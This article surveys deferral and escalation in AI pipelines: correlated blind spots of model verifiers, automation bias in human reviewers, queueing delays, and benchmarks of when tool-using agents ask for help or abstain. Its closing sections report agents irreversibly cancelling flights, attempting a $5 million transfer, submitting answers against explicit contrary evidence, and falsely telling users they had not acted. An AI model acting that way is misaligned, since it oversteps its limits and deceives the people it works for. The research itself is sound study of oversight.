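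They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty probably does not explain much of the trend. This is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee, who define difficulty as the share of a given population that fails. By that definition, a question can be hard for language models as a group without looking hard to a person.

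Both studies tested models that are now well behind the best ones, mainly on multiple-choice questions. If the trend has continued, today's models make errors that are even more alike, but these data do not show whether it has.

### What a verifier misses

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured shared errors in a cascade more directly. In their company preprint, *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, a small "student" model solves a mathematics problem and an OpenAI model, the verifier, checks the solution without seeing the correct answer. The researchers use the correct answers to calculate the blind-spot rate, the share of the student's wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

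On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini as the verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a student model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. The rates for students with 7 to 32 billion parameters were too close to distinguish. Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to better students making subtler errors. A verifier can therefore miss a larger share of errors even if it stays the same, so an operator who upgrades the first model has to test the verifier again.

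The measured rates may be too high. Even the larger students were marked wrong on more than a fifth of the 300 problems, which seems high for school mathematics. If the automatic grading rejected some correct answers because of their format, the verifier was right to accept them.

Stronger verifiers did much better. On harder competition problems, with a 7-billion-parameter student, the blind-spot rate fell from 42% with GPT-4o-mini to between 5% and 9% with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers, and Rajput and colleagues argue that this uses up the savings the cascade was meant to provide. But 39% of the answers were wrong, and any rule that caught nearly all the errors would have to escalate close to that many. Only about 9 of the 46 points came from rejecting right answers. The bigger problem is that the student is wrong so often, and that the strong verifier has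 to read every answer.

### Training on the escalation signal

Each escalated case also yields a better answer from the stronger model. To make the cascade cheaper, the operator can fine-tune the student on these answers so that it makes fewer errors and escalates less. Rajput and colleagues tested this approach in a loop. In each round, the student answered a batch of problems, the verifier rejected some of the answers, and a teacher model wrote replacements. The researchers then retrained the student on all the replacements so far.

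This training data never includes wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The loop therefore does not directly train the student to avoid such errors, although the student may learn to avoid some of them as it improves in general.

In the experiment, the student did not improve. With a 7-billion-parameter student and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32% over the rounds, compared with about 13% for a cascade whose student was not retrained. The verifier's estimate stayed near 3% throughout, so an operator who monitored only that estimate would not have seen the decline.

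This was a single training run, so another could turn out differently. Training also failed with every teacher tested, possibly because the rejected problems were the hardest and the teachers' style was unfamiliar to the student. The results therefore don't show that all such loops fail. The gap between 3% and the true error rate is stronger evidence, because the gap appeared even without retraining.

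Rajput and colleagues simulated a loop that does improve the student. The true error rate fell from 33% to 25% and then levelled off, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 5%. The size of the blind spot was an assumption of the simulation, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how a real cascade would perform.

### A ceiling on what more verifiers can do

An operator might add more verifiers and accept an answer only if all of them do. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how far this can go. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, and no verifier ever rejects a right answer. Of the 200 wrong answers, a tenth are so convincing that no verifier ever catches them. Even with an unlimited number of verifiers, those 20 errors remain among 820 accepted answers, so the share of right answers cannot exceed

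800/820 = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 97.6%

In general, if a share p of the answers is right and a share b of the errors can't be caught by any verifier, the ceiling is p/(p + (1 − p)b). The next table shows how quickly the system approaches this ceiling if each verifier independently catches 70% of the other 180 errors. The last column shows the prediction from testing the first verifier, finding that it misses 37% of all errors, and assuming that every later one will do the same.

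| Verifiers | Wrong answers left | Share right | Predicted share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| 2 | 36.2 | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| 3 | 24.9 | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 20.4 | 97.5% | 99.8% |

The prediction is exact for one verifier, so testing that verifier alone would not reveal the problem. The prediction becomes less accurate as more verifiers are added, because the errors that survive the first checks are the ones that verifiers tend to miss.

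Adding verifiers brings diminishing returns even if every error has some chance of being caught. In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are right and a verifier catches 70% of errors on average, but some errors are much harder to catch than others. After ten verifiers, 1.8% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 3,000 times the share expected if the verifiers missed errors independently.

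Real verifiers also reject some right answers, so adding more verifiers can make the accepted answers less reliable. In another of Han's examples, a verifier accepts on average 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right rises from 50% to 79% with five verifiers, then falls to 62% with twenty. It falls because fewer right answers than wrong ones would pass every verifier, however many were added. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, so the size of real verifiers' blind spots remains unknown.

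The same reasoning applies to the 16 accepted errors in our example with 1,000 cases. Suppose the operator adds a checker that reads all 800 accepted answers, and someone correctly resolves every case it rejects. If the checker has an independent 5% chance of missing each error, 0.8 errors remain on average. But if it can never catch 8 of the 16 and misses 5% of the other 8, then 8.4 remain, and the system's total errors fall from 46 to 38.4 instead of 30.8. Adding a second checker that can't catch the same 8 errors would only reduce the 8.4 to about 8.0. And if the first checker wrongly rejects 5% of the 784 right answers, someone has to review about 39 right answers along with the 7.6 errors it catches.

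### What diversity buys

Replacing a checker with one that makes different errors can improve reliability more than adding another of the same kind. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods, and shows that using different methods reduces the chance of several programs failing together. The extended model replaces the variance of difficulty with a covariance, which measures how far the cases that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. In the earlier example, each version had a 41% chance of failing on the hardest tenth of cases. If a second method has its own hardest tenth, with no overlap, both fail on 0.09% of cases, which is lower than if their failures were independent.

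Using a model from another developer is the easiest change, but evidence from Kim and colleagues and from Goel and colleagues suggests that it often isn't enough. Han cites *Nine judges, two effective votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine leading models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, four verifiers cut the final error rate from 25% to 14%, but the verifiers were designed to have independent blind spots.

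Tools can differ from the answering model much more. A convincing explanation does not change a calculator's result, and running a program can reveal a crash that a reader would miss. But tools check only what someone asks them to check. If a model misreads a specification and then writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass all of them. Knight and Leveson's reply suggests that people who write tests may likewise overlook the same things as people who write programs. It cites a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures.

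A person can add information that the model lacks, such as a patient's history or the result of a phone call. But people tend to struggle with the cases that are hard for the model. For example, annotators agreed less with the majority on the pairs of chatbot answers that an automated cascade left unjudged. Seeing the model's answer first can also sway reviewers towards the same error.

### Measuring shared errors

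The most direct way to measure shared errors is to run both stages on the same labelled cases, count how often both are wrong, and compare that count with the one expected if their errors were independent. For a checker, the test has to use wrong answers from the model it will check. Han cites *Self-correction bench* (Tsui, 2025), in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they were presented as coming from elsewhere. A checker can miss 5% of another model's errors but more than half of those made by the model it checks, as in the example with 8.4 remaining errors.

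Such tests need many errors, which are rare in a good system. If a checker misses 8 of 16 accepted errors, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 25% to 75%. To claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5%, the operator needs 59 errors, and the checker must catch them all. Finding that many errors takes about 3,700 labelled cases at an accepted-error risk of 1.6%. Errors from easier or harder test sets are quicker to collect but may not resemble the ones the system makes in use.

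Han proposes a cheaper first test for verifiers whose verdicts vary from run to run, which is to run the verifier twice on each wrong answer. If it accepts 30% of them on a single run, independence predicts that it will accept 9% both times. If it accepts 15.3% both times, the correlation between the two verdicts is

(0.153 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3

A high correlation means that running the same verifier again will help less than the simple argument suggests. But two runs are too few to estimate the ceiling. After five runs in Han's simulations, errors that a verifier always accepted looked almost the same as errors it accepted 97% of the time. The difference became clear with 50 runs. An operator who uses different verifiers has to test them together, because repeated runs of one verifier provide no information about another.

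The operator also has to count the cases on which all the verifiers fail together, because measuring every pair does not determine that number. Suppose each of three verifiers misses half of all errors, and each pair misses a quarter together, as independence predicts. All three together could still miss anywhere from 0% to 25% of errors. *When does combining language models help?* (Josef Chen, 2026), which Han cites, proves more generally that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail at once.

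Once the system is in use, the operator also needs to audit a random sample of accepted answers, because the verifier's records don't identify the errors it accepted. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, auditing 40% of answers and training on the corrections lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%. A much smaller sample can still detect a large problem. If the verifier's estimate of the error rate is 3% but the true rate is 14%, an audit of 200 delivered answers should find about 28 errors instead of the expected 6.

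The auditor should not be a model similar to the verifier. Kim and colleagues found that when one model's answers served as the answer key, less accurate models appeared better than they were, because the errors they shared with that model counted as correct. An audit that used such a key could miss the same errors as the verifier and still confirm the verifier's 3%.

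## The human reviewer as the last stage

In many deferring systems the last stage is a person, and the operator may know that person's error rate only from ordinary work. In the example with 1,000 cases, the reviewer's assumed error rate was 5% in general but 15% on deferred cases. Some gap of this kind is likely in practice because deferred cases are harder, reviewers often see the model's answer, wrong answers may be rare among those they check, and their workload varies.

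### Accuracy on the cases handed on

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested people on images that a deferral rule had picked out. The images came from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Most show no animal, so an AI model filters out the empty ones and defers when its score falls in an uncertain range. The researchers set this range so that the model deferred about 1% of images. In labels collected earlier, a single volunteer agreed with the consensus of several volunteers on 96% of images, and the model agreed with it on 97%.

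They then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred images, half of which the model had classified wrongly. On images shown with no information about the model, the participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The drop from 96% overstates the effect of difficulty, because the participants and the volunteers were different people and the volunteers' own labels had helped form the consensus.

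It is fairer to compare the participants with the model on the same kind of image. Across the two conditions that hid the model's prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images it classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong, so they did no better than chance on the images where they could have corrected it. The model was right on 57.7% of all deferred images. Weighting the participants' results to match that mix gives them about 60%. Deferring to them would therefore raise accuracy by about two percentage points on 1% of the images, a negligible gain overall.

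### What to tell the reviewer

Bondi and colleagues also varied whether the message with each image included the model's decision to defer, its prediction, both or neither. Telling people about the deferral raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, perhaps because they looked harder at an image they expected to be difficult. Showing them the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Accuracy was highest, at 61.9%, when people were told about the deferral but not shown the prediction.

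Showing the prediction did harm because wrong predictions lowered accuracy more than right ones raised it. When the prediction was the only information shown, a right one raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. If those effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help only when the model was right on more than 63% of the deferred cases, since 8.7/(5.1 + 8.7) = 0.63. A model that defers its least certain cases will often fall short of that.

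Mentioning a deferral can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. It has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease called COPD), each with its own treatment, and a patient can have any combination of them. Each clinician decided how to treat the patients in written cases, first three without AI and then six with it. A random half of the clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of 28 predictions that the researchers knew to be mostly wrong. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so a poor deferral rule can't explain the results.

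The table covers only the conditions for which the model's prediction was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The difference in accuracy between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was. An operator who looked only at accuracy could overlook this rise, which matters because a missed treatment may harm these patients more than an unnecessary one.

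Clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm, before continuing, that a deferral does not mean the condition is absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it to mean that, or that the causes still on the screen may have come to mind more easily. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had. Experience with such tools might therefore help, but the study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

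Participants in the Serengeti study answered one yes-or-no question per image, while the clinicians in the other experiment saw a deferral next to predictions for other causes of the same illness. Simulations of deferring systems usually combine the model's answers with decisions that people made earlier on their own. Neither experiment supports this method, so an operator needs to test reviewers with the messages they will see.

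### When reviewers see a wrong answer

Some of the best evidence on over-reliance comes from computer-aided detection in mammography, where software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and a trained reader decides whether to recall the patient. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what readers do when the software misses a cancer. The study used 60 cases, 30 of which had cancer. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and put no marks on the other 9. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and 19 other readers later saw them without.

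| Cancers, by what the software did | Recalled by readers with marks | Recalled by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct area marked | 81% | 90% |
| Only wrong areas marked | 53% | 66% |
| Nothing marked | 21% | 46% |

The unmarked cancers were hard for everyone, but readers who had the software recalled fewer than half as many of them as readers who didn't. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Without those six, readers with the software still recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

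The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after the surprising results of the first. Readers with the software also recalled fewer healthy patients and fewer of the correctly marked cancers, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That reluctance could explain part of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers, but probably not all of it, because the gap on correctly marked cancers was only 9 points and not statistically significant.

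Relying on the absence of marks makes some sense. The software marked about two places per case, mostly false alarms, so a case with no marks was more likely than usual to be healthy. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers searched unmarked X-rays less thoroughly, while others noticed something odd but took the lack of a mark as reassurance. The strategy works on average but fails on the cancers the software misses, which most need a careful reader.

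An average can hide this kind of harm. In an earlier trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the software, and it made no significant difference overall. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data by how skilled each reader was and how hard each cancer was to detect. With the software, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most skilled found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

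The same people read the same cases both ways, so a difference between groups of readers can't explain this result. But the loss is about 13 of 90 readings, from six readers and 15 cancers, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. If the result holds up, it is a problem for systems that send the hardest cases to the best people along with the model's output.

### When the combination beats its parts

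These examples could be unusual, so a larger sample helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, measuring each effect in standard deviations to make different tasks comparable. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone.

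The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same screen and the same kind of participants for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. When it was to classify birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

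In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The results therefore apply more to a reviewer who checks a model's answers than to a system that divides cases between people and AI. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to tell whether dividing the work is better.

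### Reviewing a language model's reasoning

Language models can give reviewers a written argument as well as an answer. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 online workers to check one argument each for factual or logical errors. Every argument was about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers took sound arguments written by GPT-4V, a 2023 model, and inserted one error into some of them.

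| Argument | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No error inserted | 15.5% |
| A necessary step left out | 39.4% |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% |
| An invented detail added | 66.3% |

Since 15.5% of participants reported an error in sound arguments, some of the 39.4% who reported an omission were probably guessing too. Omissions were also the most common error in the models' unedited reasoning, and AI models given the same checking task missed them far more often than other types of error. A person and an automated verifier can therefore both be weak at catching omissions.

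Participants who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system more and report fewer errors. Confident wording, with phrases like "without doubt", reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but had almost no effect on how much participants said they trusted the system. The 39% estimate combines sound and flawed arguments, so part of the reduction may come from fewer false alarms.

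The participants were not experts, and moral questions have no agreed answers to check against, so professionals who review contracts or code may do better. But the researchers asked directly about errors, which probably made people more alert than they would be in everyday use. The experiment gives a reason to ask reviewers what is missing from an argument, and to remove confident wording before they read it.

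### When errors are rare

All of these experiments contained far more errors than most reviewers see at work. In the earlier example, a reviewer could approve all 800 accepted answers unread and be right 98% of the time, so the operator needs to know what share of the 16 errors the reviewer catches. The same problem arises when a coding agent asks a person to approve one harmless command after another.

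How often errors occur may also change how people work. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which readers' accuracy on test sets, which contained many more cancers than usual, correlated little with their accuracy in the clinic. They also found signs that readers adjust to how many cancers they expect and how many they expect the software to miss.

These expectations can be slow to change. The readers in their first study knew the software from the earlier trial, where it had missed about a third of the cancers. It missed two thirds in the new set, but nobody told the readers this. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same share as before, and five found its marks more useful than before. Reviewers may similarly fail to notice when an update makes a model worse.

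### What a queue does to reliability

Delays grow very quickly as a reviewer gets busier. Suppose one reviewer can handle 20 cases an hour on average, cases arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. Let λ be the number of arrivals per hour, T the average time in hours from a case's arrival to its decision, and L the average number of cases waiting or under review. In the standard model of such a queue, a new case finds L cases ahead of it, so L + 1 reviews of three minutes each have to finish before it is done:

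T = (L + 1)/20

The average number of cases in the queue also equals the arrival rate times the average time each one spends there, so L = λT. Putting this into the first equation gives

T = 1/(20 − λ)

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Cases that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | almost none |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes | 0.7% |
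| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 13.5% |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 36.8% |

Going from 18 to 19 arrivals doubles the average time. At 20 or more, the queue keeps growing and there is no stable average.

A cautious threshold can be counterproductive because it can delay decisions. Suppose the model receives 100 cases an hour, a decision that takes more than an hour counts as a failure, and the operator raises the share of deferred cases from 18% to 19%. Deferring one more case in every 100 can prevent at most one wrong answer. But late decisions rise from 2.4 to 7.0 per 100 cases, so the system becomes less reliable even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

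Average load can also be misleading. If 10 cases an hour arrive during four quiet hours and 25 an hour during the next four, the average is 17.5, which seems manageable. But the queue grows by about five cases an hour during the busy period, leaving about 20 cases, or an hour's work, at the end. The model also assumes that the reviewer keeps the same pace and accuracy under pressure. A reviewer who hurries may shorten the queue but make more errors, so the operator has to measure accuracy in busy hours as well.

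### Rules that take the queue into account

The cost rule can include the queue if the cost of a hand-over depends on how many cases are already waiting. In work on language models and overloaded experts, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove that the best policy hands a question on when the model's chance of being right is below

1 − M/c_w

where c_w is the cost of a wrong answer, as before. M is the cost of the expert's review plus all the extra waiting that this hand-over causes, for this question and for later ones.

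In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. In each round, one question arrives and the experts have a 35% chance of finishing one. Without the waiting penalty, the confidence threshold for review would be 75%. The final round is simple enough to work out by hand because no later questions can be held up.

| Questions already waiting | Expected wait for a new one | Cost of that wait | Threshold |
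|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 rounds | 0.06 | 69% |
| 4 | 13.3 rounds | 0.40 | 35% |
| 7 | 21.9 rounds | 0.66 | 9% |

The threshold never exceeds 69%. With seven questions waiting, the system should return an answer that is only 10% likely to be right, because waiting for the expert would be even worse. That makes sense only if the user can tolerate a wrong answer. If not, the formula's penalty for a wrong answer is too low, or the system needs a fallback that declines to answer.

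Saketos and colleagues also let the system learn during use how reliable the model is. The system finds out whether an answer was right only after it hands the question to the expert and the expert deals with it. A few lucky right answers at some confidence level can therefore lead the system to accept all answers at that level, and it then gets no more evidence about them. Their algorithm avoids this by using a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy, so it hands on more questions until it has enough evidence.

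They tested the algorithm in simulations, using the share of 20 generated answers that agreed as the confidence score. On medical exam questions, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. A rule that took the score at face value had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of their algorithm. On two sets of mathematics questions, where the score was more informative, this rule did about as well as the standard version of the algorithm. The simulated experts always gave the right answer, however long the queue, so the results cover delay but not the reviewer errors described above.

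Another approach is to limit how many cases each person receives. As Saketos and colleagues describe it, Alves and colleagues (2024) assign cases to several experts, each with a workload limit, using estimates of each expert's errors from past data. An invented example shows why the assignments have to be made together. Ana has a 5% chance of error on case 1 and 10% on case 2, Ben's chances are 10% and 40%, and each can take one case. If Ana gets case 1 because she is better at it than Ben, Ben gets case 2 and the expected number of errors is 0.45. Giving Ana case 2 and Ben case 1 lowers it to 0.20.

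### The dispute over human oversight

Some researchers conclude that human review is a poor safeguard. Bondi and colleagues cite experiments by Green and Chen (2019) in which people used a model's risk scores to decide on loans and whether to detain defendants before trial. The participants were biased and did not take proper account of how well the model performed, no matter how the researchers presented its scores. Ben Green has since argued against policies that rely on a person to oversee government algorithms. In his view, people often cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms. He wants agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

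The experiments on clinicians and mammogram readers support Green's claim that having a qualified person in the loop does not guarantee reliability. But Bondi and colleagues also cite a 2020 study of a child maltreatment hotline, in which call screeners recognised many of a risk tool's mistakes even though the tool influenced their decisions. A weak reviewer also does not justify letting the model decide alone, since the model may be even worse on the cases it defers. If neither is good enough, it may be better not to use the system for those cases at all. Green's demand for evidence seems right either way, and the remaining disagreement is about whether better working conditions can make reviewers reliable enough.

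One proposal is to improve the reviewer's interface. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, so adding information to the screen is not very promising. Hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own seems more likely to work. Telling people to look for themselves first may not be enough, because the mammogram readers had received that instruction and the software still seemed to influence them. But hiding the answer also means that reviewers lose its benefit when the model is right.

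Operators can also mix in test cases with known answers, including known model errors, without telling reviewers which they are. This measures the share of errors that reviewers catch with their usual screen and workload. The first study by Alberdi and colleagues was similar, since the readers did not know that the set contained so many missed cancers. The estimates are rough unless there are many test cases. If a reviewer misses 10 of 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 13% to 41%. Planting errors also makes errors more common. This may keep reviewers alert, but the measured rate may not hold once the planting stops. Test cases also take up reviewers' time, and for the reviewer with 18 arrivals an hour, adding one test case an hour doubles the average wait.

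A reviewer who is unsure should also be able to pass the case to a second person. The mammogram readers could mark a case for discussion instead of deciding it alone, which avoids some forced guesses. This doesn't catch errors that the first reviewer is confident in, and a second person who sees the same output may make the same mistake. All 20 readers with the software missed the same two cancers. Of the 19 readers without it, six recalled one and four recalled the other. Both cancers were barely visible if at all, so some of those recalls may have been luck. Still, the second person should judge the case before seeing the software's marks or the first reviewer's opinion. The second person's queue will usually be shorter than the first reviewer's only if most cases stop at the first reviewer.

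## Escalation by agents that use tools

In the systems described so far, each stage receives a complete case and decides once whether to answer it. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, which might query a database, edit a file or make a payment. At every step, it has to decide whether to continue or ask for help. The need for help may become clear only after the agent has done something that nobody can undo. An early mistake also changes what the agent sees later. Often there is no separate deferral rule, so the agent itself decides whether to ask someone.

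### From reliable steps to reliable tasks

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, all of them have to be right, and each has an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance of completing the task is then

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605

so about four tasks in ten fail. To complete 99% of tasks, the agent could make only about one error in 5,000 steps.

The steps of a real task are not independent, so an error rate of 1% per step can produce very different error rates per task. With 50 steps per task, the share of tasks containing an error can range from 1%, if the errors all fall in the same few tasks, to 50%, if no task contains more than one. A guarantee that at most 1% of steps are wrong therefore allows errors in up to half of all tasks. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, so some tasks with an error still succeed.

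A per-step guarantee also holds only for steps like those in the calibration set. Suppose the agent picks the wrong table at step 5 and writes every later query correctly, but for that table. Someone who checks each step against its input would find one error in 50 steps, yet the result is useless. If the calibration steps came mostly from tasks that were going well, the guarantee provides little assurance about steps that follow a mistake.

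Hand-overs add up in the same way. If an agent has an independent 2% chance of handing each step to a person, it will handle 98% of steps itself but complete only 36% of 50-step tasks without interrupting someone.

### Asking for missing information

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for information that they can't find themselves. The researchers took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks from existing benchmarks and planted gaps in them, usually three to five per task. In 42% of the gaps, information is missing. For example, one question asks about "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names schools in the south. The researchers kept a task only if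 models almost never solved it without asking and at least one model usually solved it when given all the answers.

Most of these gaps appear only after the work has begun. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the database, and 11% when it could not.

The "human" in this benchmark is a language model with a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets a gap on the list, the model returns the stored answer. Otherwise it replies that the question is irrelevant. The main measure, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that target a gap) with recall (the share of gaps that the agent asks about):

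Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a good Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps, it has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The table shows three of the four models in the main experiment. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
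|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |

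Trinh and colleagues attribute the fall to poor judgement about when to ask. That seems right, but the fall looks so steep partly because the agent must resolve every gap to complete a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would do so at least once on 36% of tasks. That 36% is close to the 39.3% that Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks, but a user who runs the agent only once should expect a lower success rate.

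The simulated human also makes the test harder in some ways. In validation, it recognised only 91% of valid questions. If its mistakes are independent, an agent that asks one valid question about each of four gaps will have at least one rejected in about 31% of tasks, although it can rephrase and try again. If a question covers two gaps, the simulated human fills only one. A colleague would probably be more forgiving, but could also be busy or wrong, whereas the simulated human immediately gives the correct answer. The scores therefore do not predict how well an agent would work with real people.

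According to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the prompt tells the agents that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask about anything they cannot resolve. Yet in 8 of the 20 database failures in which Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or made up information, it submitted an answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong. Trinh and colleagues regard this as a stable trait of the model, but 20 cases is a small sample for that conclusion.

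Later models have improved unevenly. Across both kinds of task, GPT-5.5 solved 29%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4. On the programming tasks, the share solved rose from 1% to 32%, and recall rose from 27% to 55%. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27.7%, compared with 24.3% for Opus 4.6, but the leaderboard gives margins of about five points either way, so this difference may be chance. The jump between the two GPT models suggests that figures like these go out of date quickly.

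Training can help too. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Recall, precision and the share of solved tasks all rose, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. The test sets had only 30 tasks each. The same simulated human also answered questions during training and testing, so the model may have partly learned how to phrase questions for it.

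These rewards also reflect an assumption about how disruptive interruptions are. In a task with four gaps, finding a new gap earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. An operator whose experts are busy would want a larger penalty for irrelevant questions.

### Stopping before the damage

Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent avoids unnecessary questions when nothing is missing. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether an agent acts when it should and whether it refuses or asks when acting would be wrong. It uses 263 pairs of tasks, and the two versions in each pair differ by a single change that makes acting wrong. In one of the changed versions, an agent has to write a briefing from an approved 2024 document, but the official register lists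 the approved version as 2025.

An agent passes a pair only if it correctly handles both the version of the task it should do and the version it should not. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random passes at most a quarter of the pairs. Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. Gemini correctly handled 90.5% of the tasks it should do and 65.4% of those it should not, while Opus 4.7 handled 76.5% and 79.0%. Opus 4.7 is therefore the better choice for an operator who worries about harmful actions, and Gemini for one who mainly wants tasks finished.

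On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should not. They did best when they lacked a tool for the job and worst when two sources of evidence conflicted. In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during the work, the agent continued even though a tool had already returned the evidence it needed.

The order of an agent's actions matters because some cannot be undone. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then told the user that it had not. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the runs that involved changing something. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

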